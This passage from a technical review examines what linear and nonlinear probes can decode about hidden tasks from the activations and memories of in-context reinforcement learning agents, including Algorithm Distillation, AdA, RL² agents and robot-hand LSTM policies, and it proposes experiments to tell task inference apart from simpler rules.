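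The bandit experiment is better evidence of a learning procedure. During training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, and at test time the even-numbered arms were. AD still did nearly as well as UCB, so it had not just learned to favor odd-numbered arms. However, UCB is a short formula based on counts and averages, so learning it does not show that the grid-world networks learned anything like A3C.

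Laskin and colleagues also filled the context with behaviour from source agents at various stages of training, from nearly random to nearly expert. AD improved on all of them until it was close to optimal, and improved faster when the starting policy was better. This fits gradual policy improvement, but it could also fit Marks's rule, because poor policies find fewer rewards and an agent following the rule would then have to search for longer. Comparing only contexts with exactly one reward would help to distinguish the two, since Marks's rule predicts an immediate return to the goal however poor the rest of the context was, apart from his allowance for imitating novices.

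On the theoretical side, Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that a very small transformer can carry out a real learning update. One of their examples is SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of an action as v · φ, where φ is a vector of features of the state and action. For each transition, SARSA computes an error

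δ = r + γ v · φ′ − v · φ,

where φ′ describes the next state and action and γ is the discount factor. It then adds αδφ to v, with α as the step size. In Liang and Lai's construction, each context token contains φ, γφ′ and r, and a final token contains v. The attention scores equal the errors δ, the attention values equal αφ, and averaging their products over the context gives the update. A single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax, is enough.

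Liang and Lai also prove that training can find these weights if it starts close enough to them and the training tasks are varied enough. But their network receives v as an input and learns to match the teacher's updated v, while an AD network receives neither and learns only from actions. The result shows that an in-context learning procedure does not always need a large network, and it suggests probing for the error δ at each context token.

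### Decoding outside the training family

Decoding the goal's location from a Dark Room model would not settle the dispute, because Marks's rule needs the location and a learning procedure would probably produce it too. The two accounts do make different predictions for tasks unlike those in training.

| New task for a Dark Room model | Marks's rule | A general learning procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Square A pays on 20% of visits and B on 80%, and the latest reward came from A | The decoded target is A | The activations encode a higher value for B |
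| The left and right controls are swapped | The goal is decodable, but the agent keeps walking away from it | The activations come to encode the new effects of the controls, and the agent corrects itself |
| A box pays only if the agent has fetched a key | The decoded target is the box, even without the key | The decoded target is the key until the agent has it |

The last row resembles a test that Marks proposed. He wrote that if an agent trained on Dark Room learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, he would consider this strong evidence of a fairly general learning algorithm.

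If the agent succeeded at the new task, its behaviour alone could show that it had worked out what the task was. Decoding would be more useful if the agent failed, because it could help distinguish a network that has not worked out the task from one that represents the task correctly but has no suitable policy. For example, if the controls were swapped and the goal could still be decoded correctly, the second explanation would be more likely.

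A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because unfamiliar tasks may change the activations so much that a probe fitted in Dark Room no longer works even though the information is still there. The experimenter should therefore fit a second probe on some of the new tasks and test it on others. If only the second probe works, the network still encodes the information, but in a different way.

### The nearest evidence

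*From Memories to Maps*, the closest mechanistic study of in-context reinforcement learning, examined DPTs. For AD, Laskin and colleagues published attention maps from five training runs, which show the networks attending to steps in several earlier episodes when they choose an action. This pattern is consistent with both Marks's rule and a learning procedure, because attention weights show where information could come from but not what that information is.

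Ma and colleagues tested what happens when task information leaves the context window. Their networks made 50 pulls in a bandit, took a series of random actions with no reward, and then made 50 more pulls. An AD model with a 50-step window lost its earlier experience and had to explore again. A model with a 300-step window handled a 50-step interruption, the length used in training, but did much worse after 100 or 200 steps. Even the longest sequence fits into 300 steps, so the early pulls were still in the context. A likely reason for the failure is that the model had never trained on such late positions. Probing it for the arms' average rewards would show whether it no longer extracted them or extracted them but failed to use them.

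Ma and colleagues' own design compresses older steps into a small set of memory tokens (15 in the bandit task), and it performed about as well as UCB after all of these interruptions. Once the early pulls have left the recent window, anything the network retains about them must be in those tokens. The tokens are therefore an obvious place to probe, but Ma and colleagues measured only performance.

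In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) changed how AD looks things up by adding an attention layer with a fixed rule. The layer finds earlier places in the context where the same short sequence occurred and attends only to the matching steps. In the grid worlds, a match could require either identical states alone or identical actions, rewards and states. For images, they first converted each picture into a grid of discrete codes.

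In Dark Room, with 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories, finding good training settings took about 20 random trials with the new layer and more than 400 without it. In Key-to-Door, AD with the new layer reached near-optimal performance with up to 27 times less data than the original AD. Neither version learned to generalise from only ten Dark Room goals.

Matching past states evidently helps AD, but both sides of the dispute could explain why. An agent that replays a successful route needs a record of what it did the last time it was on the current square, and so does an agent that estimates the value of each action from earlier visits. Tabular Q-learning, Zisman and colleagues' source algorithm for the grid worlds, keeps a separate value for every action in every state. The experiments also don't show that ordinary AD networks develop this matching on their own. The experiments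 do suggest probing for information tied to the current square, such as the last action taken there and the reward that followed, in addition to the goal.

The nearest probing evidence comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025). Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues at Google trained six-layer transformers to predict the actions of expert agents in a 7 × 7 gridworld. Each agent had to visit coloured squares in a particular order, and its route consisted of subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours. The network received the agent's observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels, so it could infer the current subgoal only from the agent's behaviour.

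Averaged over ten training runs, linear probes predicted the subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle of the network onward. With four equally common subgoals, chance would be 25%. Accuracy may have been limited by steps at which the agent had just started on a new subgoal, when its moves did not yet show which one it was pursuing. The probability that the probes gave to the correct subgoal rose as the agent's moves accumulated. After long training, accuracy declined near the output, possibly because the last layers increasingly kept only what the next action required.

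Kobayashi and colleagues also controlled the network's subgoals. For each subgoal, they trained a separate linear map U that changed the residual stream vector e to e + Ue. By activating these maps in the right order, they led the network through longer sequences of subgoals than it had seen in training, and in new orders, with a high success rate. The maps worked best in the middle of the network, but subgoals remained decodable well past that point. In an AD study, the layer with the best probe score may therefore not be the best place to intervene.

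Like AD, these networks had to infer a hidden goal to predict another agent's actions. But their training data came from experts, so they did not have to infer how far the agent had learned, and they had no rewards to interpret. Their loss could also include a small term for predicting the next observation, which AD's loss lacks. When that term was very small, some networks did not develop subgoal representations that the maps could control, although Kobayashi and colleagues suspect this was a quirk of their environment. The experiment makes it plausible that an AD network would represent its task in a linearly decodable form, but whether it would represent the task separately from the source agent's progress remains untested.

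## What is known about task representations in AdA?

AdA learns from reward instead of imitating another agent, so it has no source agent's progress to infer. It must learn much more about each task, because XLand 2.0's production rules change how objects behave from one task to the next, and the designers hide many of these rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports no probe of AdA's activations in its main text or appendices. Outside researchers could not easily run one, because XLand was not publicly available when Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced a small open-source substitute in *XLand-MiniGrid*. The evidence therefore comes from AdA's design and behaviour, and from an analysis of an earlier DeepMind agent.

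### What AdA receives and what it must infer

At every step, AdA receives its goal as six numbers: one for whether the goal is negated, one for the relation that must hold, and four for the shapes and colours of two objects. It also receives descriptions of up to 16 production rules, its previous action and reward, the time left and the number of trials remaining. The network combines all these inputs and the camera image into a single token.

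A probe that recovers the goal or the visible rules may therefore only be decoding information given in the input. Testing for inference requires probing for the hidden parts, whose positions are marked by placeholders in the input.

| What the designers hide | What AdA still receives | What AdA has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A whole rule | The fact that the rule exists | Its condition and its products |
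| One object, in every rule | The rest of each rule, with a numbered placeholder | Which object the placeholder stands for |
| The relation in a condition | The objects involved, with a numbered placeholder | Whether they must touch, be near each other, and so on |

AdA could infer some hidden parts of a task before it acts. The task generator starts from a goal and adds one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to obtain the goal's objects. A goal of holding a black cube therefore implies that some rule produces a black cube. A probe might decode this product at the first step, but that would only show that the network had learned how the generator builds tasks. The rule's condition is a better target for a probe because the goal reveals less about it.

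### Where AdA could store a hidden rule

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that saves the inputs to its attention layers so that later steps can attend to them. In the standard version, each of the six layers keeps its inputs from the last 300 steps. Trials last 75 to 300 steps, so a single layer can attend directly only as far back as the length of the longest trial.

Older information can still reach the current step, because the saved vectors already contain what the layers below collected from earlier steps. With six layers, information can in theory travel 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. If each trial lasts 300 steps, a rule that AdA discovers in the first trial can affect its actions in the fourth only through vectors saved in between.

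The network seems to relay older information imperfectly. Five trials take at most 1,500 steps, yet scores after five trials kept improving as the researchers extended the memory's theoretical reach from 1,800 to 4,200 steps. They suggest that the network can use saved activations directly more easily than it can use the older information those activations contain. A probe could test the relay by reading the current token after the step that revealed a rule has dropped out of every layer's memory. If the token still encodes the rule, the network must have passed it along.

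As with a DPT, training favors encoding a hidden rule in AdA only if the rule helps the model choose actions or make its predictions. Those predictions reach only four steps ahead, or about half a second.

### Evidence from behaviour

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks, giving it between 1 and 13 trials. The score was the reward in the last trial, divided by the best last-trial reward of a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. With more trials, the score rose on over 80% of the tasks, with an especially large improvement from one trial to two. AdA's weights stay fixed during a test, so the improvement must come from its memory of earlier trials.

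The task "Wrong Pair Disappears" illustrates this improvement. The agent must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the agent meets the right condition, and another destroys objects the agent needs. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations of objects and reached either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more efficiently and combined them correctly. After eight trials, its reward on the last trial was close to the further-trained agent's.

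AdA evidently retains something about what worked, but it might not be the rule. Every trial begins from the same state except for the direction the agent faces, so an agent could succeed by remembering where to go and what to pick up there, much like Marks's proposed rule for Dark Room. AdA's increasing efficiency rules out an exact replay of its first success, but not a memory of the important places. Moving the objects between trials would show whether AdA remembers the rule or the places.

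In DeepMind's demonstration experiments, a further-trained agent controlled AdA's avatar during the first trial, while AdA received the observations as usual. If the solution involved one or two rules, AdA usually triggered the correct rule straight away in the next trial. If it involved three or more, AdA tended to repeat only some of them and went back to exploring. In one task, AdA did not appear to retain the first step, which was to destroy a black sphere that would otherwise destroy the goal object. AdA can therefore retain only partial information about a task, which a single score for "task identity" would not show.

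These experiments still don't show where the information is. AdA would walk to the same objects whether it carried the working rule in the current token's residual stream or attended to the moment when the black cube appeared and retrieved what it was holding then.

Four of DeepMind's hand-designed tasks would suit a probe particularly well. They have the same layout, the same goal and three fully hidden rules each, so they look identical at the start. In one, the agent must bring together two objects of matching colour, and in another it must trigger all three rules. If all four tasks are equally common, no decoder can exceed 25% accuracy at the first step, and any later rise must come from the agent's experience.

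AdA's input also includes the number of trials remaining, which a probe could probably decode even though it has little effect. An ideal agent might explore more in the first of eight trials than when it has only one, but AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases.

### What DeepMind decoded from the earlier agent

DeepMind's researchers examined the activations of AdA's predecessor. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes that agent, which was built for XLand 1.0, an environment without production rules. A goal there consists of one or more options, each a list of conditions. The agent earns a reward when all the conditions in any one option hold, and it receives the whole goal as input.

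In AdA, a two-layer LSTM with 256 units per layer processes the observations without access to the goal, and a second module embeds the goal. The goal attention module combines the LSTM's output with the goal embedding, and the policy uses the result to choose an action.

The researchers recorded the output of each part at 60 random moments in each of 3,000 test trajectories. Without using labels, they fitted a Kohonen network to each set of activations. This network is a 30 × 30 grid of points, which fitting spreads over the data so that neighbouring points represent similar activation vectors. They assigned each moment to its nearest point and predicted a property, such as whether the agent was holding an object, from how common that property was among the moments at the same point. They counted a property as present in the activations if the balanced accuracy was at least 80%, where chance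 is 50%.

The outputs of the LSTM and the goal attention module both showed whether the episode was in its first half and whether the agent was holding an object, while the goal embedding showed neither. The researchers could also decode whether the agent was currently earning a reward, although the policy receives no reward as input and has to infer this from the images and the goal. An additional loss had encouraged this ability by training the network to predict which of the goal's conditions currently held. The same finding in AdA would mean less, because AdA receives its previous reward directly.

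No part of the network showed whether all of those predictions were correct. The researchers concluded that the agent mainly keeps track of the conditions in the option it is pursuing. This test is indirect, because a network could encode every condition fairly well without encoding whether its own predictions are right. Decoding each condition separately would be more informative.

The number of options in the goal was the only property of the task itself that the researchers tried to decode. They could decode it from the goal embedding but not from the output of the goal attention module, which suggests that the network drops this detail before it chooses an action.

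Even the positive result for the goal embedding could partly reflect memorisation of which goals belong to which point on the grid. The goal stays the same throughout an episode, so its embedding does too. The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, fewer than two for each of the grid's 900 points, and the paper describes no separate data for scoring. The agent also receives the number of options as part of its input, so decoding that number is no evidence of inference.

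The goal attention module also produces a separate value estimate for each option, so no probe is needed to see which one the agent is pursuing. In one episode, the agent was holding a black pyramid that it could place either on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first, the estimate for the whole goal was closest to the estimate for the floor option. When the sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there.

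AdA's value estimate could be useful in a similar way. In "Wrong Pair Disappears", an experimenter could compare the estimates when AdA picks up a useful object and when it picks up a useless one. If the estimates differed only after AdA had discovered the rule, they would reflect what it had learned, though AdA might not represent that knowledge as a rule.

### Decoding one factor at a time

Giving every task its own label is impractical for AdA, whose single-agent training pool alone has 25 billion tasks. AdA's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so a logistic probe with one label per task would need about 38 trillion weights, more than 100,000 times as many as AdA itself. Like the label probes for Dark Room, it would also have no label for unseen tasks.

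The alternative is to decode the parts of a task. For example, a rule may turn two objects into a third when the two touch, are near each other or have a clear line of sight between them. XLand 2.0 has four shapes and three colours, which makes 12 kinds of object, so there are 3 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 5,184 such rules. A set of small probes needs only 24 outputs to describe any of them: three for the relation and seven for each of the three objects (four for shape and three for colour).

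Because the rules have no natural order, a network need not represent either of two completely hidden rules as "rule 1". A probe for the product of rule 1 could therefore fail even if the network encodes both products. An experimenter can avoid this by probing for the result of an observable event, such as a yellow sphere coming near a black cube. Hidden objects are easier to probe because their placeholders are already numbered.

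The maximum decoding accuracy also differs between factors. A rule the agent has never triggered may be impossible to identify, while one it has just triggered may be obvious from the image because the product is in view. The start of the next trial is a better time to probe, since the world has reset but the agent's memory remains. A baseline probe on the goal, the visible rules and the current image would show how much of the score doesn't depend on memory.

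The ceiling is easy to calculate for one of AdA's hand-designed tasks, in which holding one of three spheres creates the goal object and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Suppose an experimenter makes three equally common versions, each with a different correct sphere. Before the first trial, the best decoder is right 1/3 of the time. After one trial, the agent has found the correct sphere in 1/3 of cases, and two possibilities remain in the others, so the ceiling is

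1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

After the agent tries a second sphere, the answer is certain. If the memory recorded successes but not failures, the best accuracy would be only 5/9 after one trial and 7/9 after two. Accuracy can therefore show whether the network rules out failed options, whereas in Dark Room accuracy could barely show this.

### A test in XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid makes this approach possible with much less compute. Nikulin and colleagues kept the idea of production rules but used a grid world, where their recurrent agent trained for 10 billion steps in three to five hours on one GPU. AdA's main single-agent training took about five weeks on 64 specialised chips, including a week for its teacher. XLand-MiniGrid also changes object positions at every reset, so an agent cannot succeed just by returning to where it succeeded before.

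The environment stores each goal and each rule as an array of numbers. The first number identifies the type, and the rest give its arguments, with padding to equalise the lengths. For example, rule type 3 says that two objects on neighbouring squares turn into a third. A pyramid is shape 7, a square is 6 and a ball is 5, while blue is colour 5, purple is 6 and red is 3. If each object appears as a shape followed by a colour, the rule "a blue pyramid next to a purple square becomes a red ball" is

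3, 7, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3.

Every number after the first can serve directly as a probe target. By default, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal and must infer both, whereas AdA receives the goal as input.

Suitable agents already exist. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained an in-context policy in XLand-MiniGrid without giving it the goal or the rules. In the harder benchmarks, the agent must trigger up to two rules before it can reach the goal, and up to two other rules lead to dead ends. Pappalardo asks how well the policy explores, adapts and responds to further training, not what its activations encode. Reveron-Fonseca's audit included a probe of an LSTM in this environment, but the probe decoded elapsed time in one fixed task.

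To study rules, an experimenter could train a transformer on Nikulin and colleagues' "small" benchmark, whose tasks have short chains of rules. The hardest benchmark would be a poor choice because their recurrent agent was still well short of optimal on it after a trillion steps. A probe might fail there only because the agent had never learned to infer the rules.

The test should include new combinations of familiar parts. Nikulin and colleagues tested generalisation to a different kind of novelty by removing whole types of goal from training. To hold out combinations, the experimenter could number the ten colours from 0 to 9, add the numbers for a rule's two inputs and its product, and put the rule in the test set if the total is divisible by 5. For any two input colours, this removes two of the ten possible product colours, so every pair of colours still occurs in training and only the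 combination of three is new.

These rules must be absent from both the agent's training and the data used to fit the probe. If the probe then succeeds on them, the network probably encodes the parts of a rule separately. If the probe succeeds only on familiar combinations, the network may have a separate code for each whole rule.

A probe that only lists the objects involved in rules would not show which objects belong to the same rule. Suppose the agent has learned one rule for a blue pyramid and a purple square, and another for a yellow ball and a green key. The experimenter could wait until the agent picks up the blue pyramid in a later trial, then try to decode the colour and shape of both its partner and the object the rule produces. When the agent picks up the pyramid in the first trial, before it has triggered the rule, the same probe should do no better than a baseline on the agent's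 observations.

Since each rule is an array, the experimenter can also make two versions of a task that differ in one number. Changing the last number above from 3 to 4 makes the product a green ball instead of a red one. If the starting positions and actions are the same, the agent's observations are identical until the rule fires and the ball comes into view. In the next trial, the decoded colour of the product should differ between the two versions, while the decoded partner should stay the same. The experimenter could then test whether the agent uses this information by editing the decoded partner and seeing whether the agent carries the pyramid to a different object.

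## What do recurrent agents' memories hold about the task?

An experimenter knows exactly where to probe a recurrent agent because its memory vector is all it keeps from earlier steps, whereas AdA can attend to activations it saved hundreds of steps earlier. Researchers have also trained recurrent agents on tasks simple enough to solve exactly, so they can compare an agent's memory with the correct belief at every step. This comparison would be impractical for AdA.

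### RL²

Many of these agents follow the method that Duan, Schulman and colleagues introduced in *RL²* (2016), short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights over many tasks, while the fast learning happens in the agent's memory as it works on one task.

In each training trial, the agent plays several episodes of a new task. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory between episodes and loses it when the trial ends. The training algorithm maximises the reward over the whole trial, so exploring during the first episode can increase the total. In a maze with a fixed target, for example, the best strategy is to search efficiently once and then walk straight to the target in every later episode.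 Hoppmann and Scholz point out that this balance between exploring and exploiting is implicit, since the objective has no term for it. The objective also has no term for a belief about the task.

Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a kind of recurrent network that learns how much of its old memory to keep at each step. On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, it earned an average of 83.5, compared with 76.7 for Thompson sampling and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a Bayes-optimal method for bandits with no fixed end. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method, so its memory was large enough for the problem, but reinforcement learning had not trained the network to make the best use of it.

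Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, investigated what an agent's memory carries between episodes by replacing it with the task's identity. They trained an RL² agent and a control agent, RL¹, whose memory they erased after every episode but which received the task's identity from the second episode onward. In a two-armed bandit, one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave nothing, and each of the ten pulls counted as an episode. Both agents guessed on the first pull, chose the rewarded arm from then on, and earned an average of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both agents searched in the first episode and went directly to the goal in the second.

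Alver and Precup conclude that RL²'s memory holds a belief about the task. Their experiment shows that knowing the task would be enough to produce the agent's behaviour. But with only two tasks, "this is task A" and "pull the left arm" are interchangeable, so the memory could contain either. One pull, or one visit to an end of the corridor, also reveals the task, so neither environment requires the agent to remember partial evidence, which is where a belief would differ from a simple label.

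### Two update rules

A recurrent network updates its memory h by a learned rule u,

h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t contains the last action and what the agent observed after it, including any reward. Bayes' rule updates the belief in the same way,

b_t = f(b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where a_{t−1} is the last action and o_t is the new observation. Both rules combine an old summary with the latest step and then discard the step. A network could therefore act optimally by storing b in h and learning a rule u that does the work of f. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give this parallel as their reason for looking for beliefs in recurrent memories.

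However, a rule of this form need not infer anything. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the memory is a single number that starts at 1/2. After each flip, the network computes

h_t = (h_{t−1} + x_t) / 2,

with x_t = 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Heads, tails, heads takes the memory to 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875. Tails, heads, heads takes it to 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125. With unlimited precision, every sequence ends at a different number, so this memory is a complete record of the flips. A Bayesian agent would keep only the counts, which are two heads and one tail in both cases. If every bias was equally likely at the start, those counts give heads a probability of 3/5 on the next flip.

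A memory can hold more than the belief, as with the coin, or less, since an agent can often act optimally without the full belief. It therefore helps to test both whether the belief can be recovered from the memory and whether the memory can be recovered from the belief. An ordinary probe tests only the first.

### Simulating one agent with another

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined both directions. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the next flip of a biased coin, and on four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per episode. Each LSTM's memory held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, while an exact Bayesian agent needed at most four.

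The trained agents made almost the same predictions as Bayes-optimal agents and earned about the same reward in the bandit tasks. Separate training runs differed early on but converged to the same behaviour.

To compare the agents internally, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same inputs and recorded their states. They reduced the LSTM's memory to its main directions of variation, keeping as many dimensions as the Bayesian state had, and trained a small network φ to map one agent's states to the other's. They measured two kinds of error on new episodes. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped state and the receiving agent's actual state. For output dissimilarity, they put the mapped state into the receiving agent and compared its predictions or rewards with those of the original agent. This is a stricter test than a probe because the receiving agent must be able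 to use the mapped state.

Mapping the LSTM's memory to the Bayesian state worked well by both measures, but mapping the Bayesian state to the LSTM's memory often gave noticeably different outputs. The LSTM's memory therefore contained the Bayesian state and also held information that this state did not determine.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTM keeps distinctions that a Bayesian agent drops, such as the order of the flips. The one-number memory shows why that would break the mapping. After two heads and one tail, it could be 0.4375, 0.6875 or 0.8125, depending on the order. Given only the counts, φ minimises its squared error by outputting the average, about 0.646, which is not the memory after any of the three sequences. An LSTM placed in a state like that may predict poorly. Chen and colleagues found that order also affected the action probabilities of DPTs, but the extra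 detail hardly affected behaviour in these LSTMs. Training does not penalise harmless detail, so it can remain in the network's memory.

Some of the detail is probably there before training. In the bandits, the error in mapping an LSTM's memory to the Bayesian state was often about as small for an untrained network as for a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network sends almost every history to a different state, so a flexible φ can recover the counts from that state. The few directions that they kept explained 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained memories and 93% to 98% in the untrained ones, so the high figure for trained memories is weak evidence of a compact belief. The untrained networks clearly failed to resemble Bayesian agents only when the comparison included the outputs.

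### What training keeps and discards

If a recurrent memory starts out recording nearly everything, training might still change what it retains. Lambrechts and colleagues followed this over the course of training by measuring the mutual information between memory and belief. They used the mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which trains a network T to give high scores to matching pairs of memory and belief and low scores to mismatched ones. It relies on the inequality

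I(h; b) ≥ E[T(h, b)] − log E[exp T(h, b̃)],

where b̃ is a belief from an unrelated history. Training T to make the right-hand side as large as possible brings it closer to the true value. They tested five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, the GRU, the minimal gated unit, the bistable recurrent cell and a neuromodulated version of the bistable cell. Each network learned to estimate the value of every action from the history.

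In their T-Maze, the agent sees at the start whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this until it gets there. With a corridor length of 50, mutual information and return had a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 102, or 6.67, for the 102 combinations of position and maze layout.

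Most of those bits concern the agent's position, not the task. The layout accounts for only one bit, while the 51 positions account for up to log₂ 51, or 5.67. A network could therefore exceed 5 bits without remembering where the treasure is. An estimate of 6.5 bits is more convincing, because position can explain at most 5.67 of them, leaving at least 0.83 for the layout. In a corridor of length 100, the best estimate was about 7.0 bits, and the same subtraction leaves only 0.34. Those networks achieved the maximum return, which requires remembering the layout, so their return is better evidence of that memory than the estimate is.

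The T-Maze agent is also never uncertain about the layout. Lambrechts and colleagues' Varying Mountain Hike is closer to gradual task inference. The agent walks across a mountainous map and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. It starts facing one of four directions, which it cannot see and which determines where each action takes it. The exact belief is intractable, so they approximated it with a particle filter, which represents a distribution by a set of sampled states. Returns rose sharply as mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. However, the mutual information estimate combines position and orientation, so it does not show how much the memory contained about the hidden direction. Longer training could also have raised the information and the return independently.

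In a further experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward, and let the agent observe them with noise. As a GRU trained, its memory came to hold more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, in both the T-Maze and the Mountain Hike. A random reservoir would not favour either kind, so this is good evidence that training selects information by its usefulness. The selection was incomplete, though. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. Both amounts of information also kept changing long after the policy had become optimal, so a probe's score could depend on when training stopped even if the behaviour did not.

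### A bottleneck trained to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tries to obtain a more compact belief by changing the training objective. It compares two agents, each with a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers that feeds the policy. In the standard RL² agent, the reinforcement learning loss trains every part. In the predictive agent, the recurrent layer and bottleneck learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reinforcement learning trains the policy that reads the bottleneck.

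The predictive bottleneck describes a probability distribution q_t over a hidden variable m. At each step, training raises

log p(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} | m, a_t) − β KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1}),

where m is a sample from q_t and β is a small weight. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The other penalises changes in the distribution, so the network has an incentive to revise it only when a new observation helps with prediction.

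Kuo and colleagues used six kinds of task with computable Bayesian solutions. In the Tiger task, one door hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100, and the other hides a treasure, with a reward of 10. The agent can take a penalty of 1 to listen for a hint that is right 70% or 80% of the time. In the oracle bandit, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh arm gives a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. In another task, the agent moves a cart toward a hidden goal at one of two places. There are also versions of the bandit and Tiger tasks in which the hidden state changes over time.

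They then applied Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test. The table gives the state dissimilarity from the Bayesian belief to the network, which is the harder direction. Lower values are better.

| Task | Standard agent, recurrent layer | Standard agent, bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Changing bandit with two similar arms | 0.103 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
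| Tiger, 80% accurate hints | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accurate hints | 0.354 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.023 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 0.360 | 0.305 | 0.132 |

Squared error depends on a layer's size and scale, so comparing the two bottlenecks is fairer than comparing a bottleneck with a recurrent layer. The predictive bottleneck was closer to the belief in all of these tasks. The standard agent's bottleneck had the same number of units, so a narrow layer alone does not explain the result.

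The improvement did not extend to the memory. In the two-armed bandit, the predictive agent's recurrent layer had a dissimilarity of 0.214, worse than the standard agent's 0.114. Prediction had produced a compact belief in the layer that reads the memory, but the memory still held much else. The error in the easier direction, mapping the standard agents' recurrent layers to the belief, was never above 0.012. A probe would therefore have found the belief in all of these agents, and only the reverse mapping showed how much more their memories contained.

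The extra contents did little harm to behaviour in most tasks, and both agents came close to the optimal return. The standard agent fell short in the moving Tiger task with 70% accurate hints and in the oracle bandit, where it learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the answer. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to a poor representation. Decoding the belief from the standard agent's recurrent layer gave an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.065 from its bottleneck. The answer was probably still in the memory but lost before it reached the policy, although the recurrent layer's error varied considerably between training runs.

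Kuo and colleagues also argue that the better representation helps an agent generalise. When they trained agents on the moving Tiger task with 70% accurate hints and tested them with 80% accurate hints, the predictive agent's return was −15.9 and the standard agent's was −25.6. But the predictive agent had already learned the training task better, so the gap may not be due to better generalisation.

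### Physical parameters in the memories of robots

In robotics, the hidden part of a task is often the physics. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) trained LSTM policies in simulations with randomly varied physical parameters, then ran them on a real humanoid hand. The policies did not receive the parameters, so they had to adapt to each cube from experience.

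Akkaya and colleagues trained a probe on the sum of the LSTM's two state vectors to decode what the policies had inferred. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. On newly drawn simulations, it did little better than chance at the first step. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass.

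They suggest that the policy stores what its task requires, since a cube's size affects how its faces turn more than the cube's mass does. In support, they found more information about mass in a policy that reorients a solid block by tossing it. But tossing a block also produces better evidence about its mass. Without a decoding ceiling for each parameter, it is hard to tell whether the cube policy discarded information about mass or never received much.

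The same problem affects their estimate of how much information about the cube's size the policy's memory held. When a probe sorted the cube into one of eight size ranges, its uncertainty fell from about 3 bits to 2 within five seconds. Akkaya and colleagues take the remaining 2 bits as a sign that the policy stores only what it needs, but the policy could also have had too little evidence about the size, or the probe could have missed information in the memory. They fitted this probe only to memories from 4.8 seconds into an episode, so its readings at other times are less reliable.

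For the block policies, accuracy on size rose from 68% to 83% as the training simulations became more varied, as expected if varied physics forces a policy to identify its environment. But the policies with more varied training had generally also trained for longer, which could account for some of the increase.

Interventions on the memory and the physics give better evidence that the policy uses what it has learned. In simulation, the time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds over successive flips, to about 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory, flips became slower and then sped up again. Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact slowed the policy in a similar way but caused more failures than erasing the memory. Outdated information was apparently worse than none, which makes sense if the policy was acting on what its memory held about the old physics.

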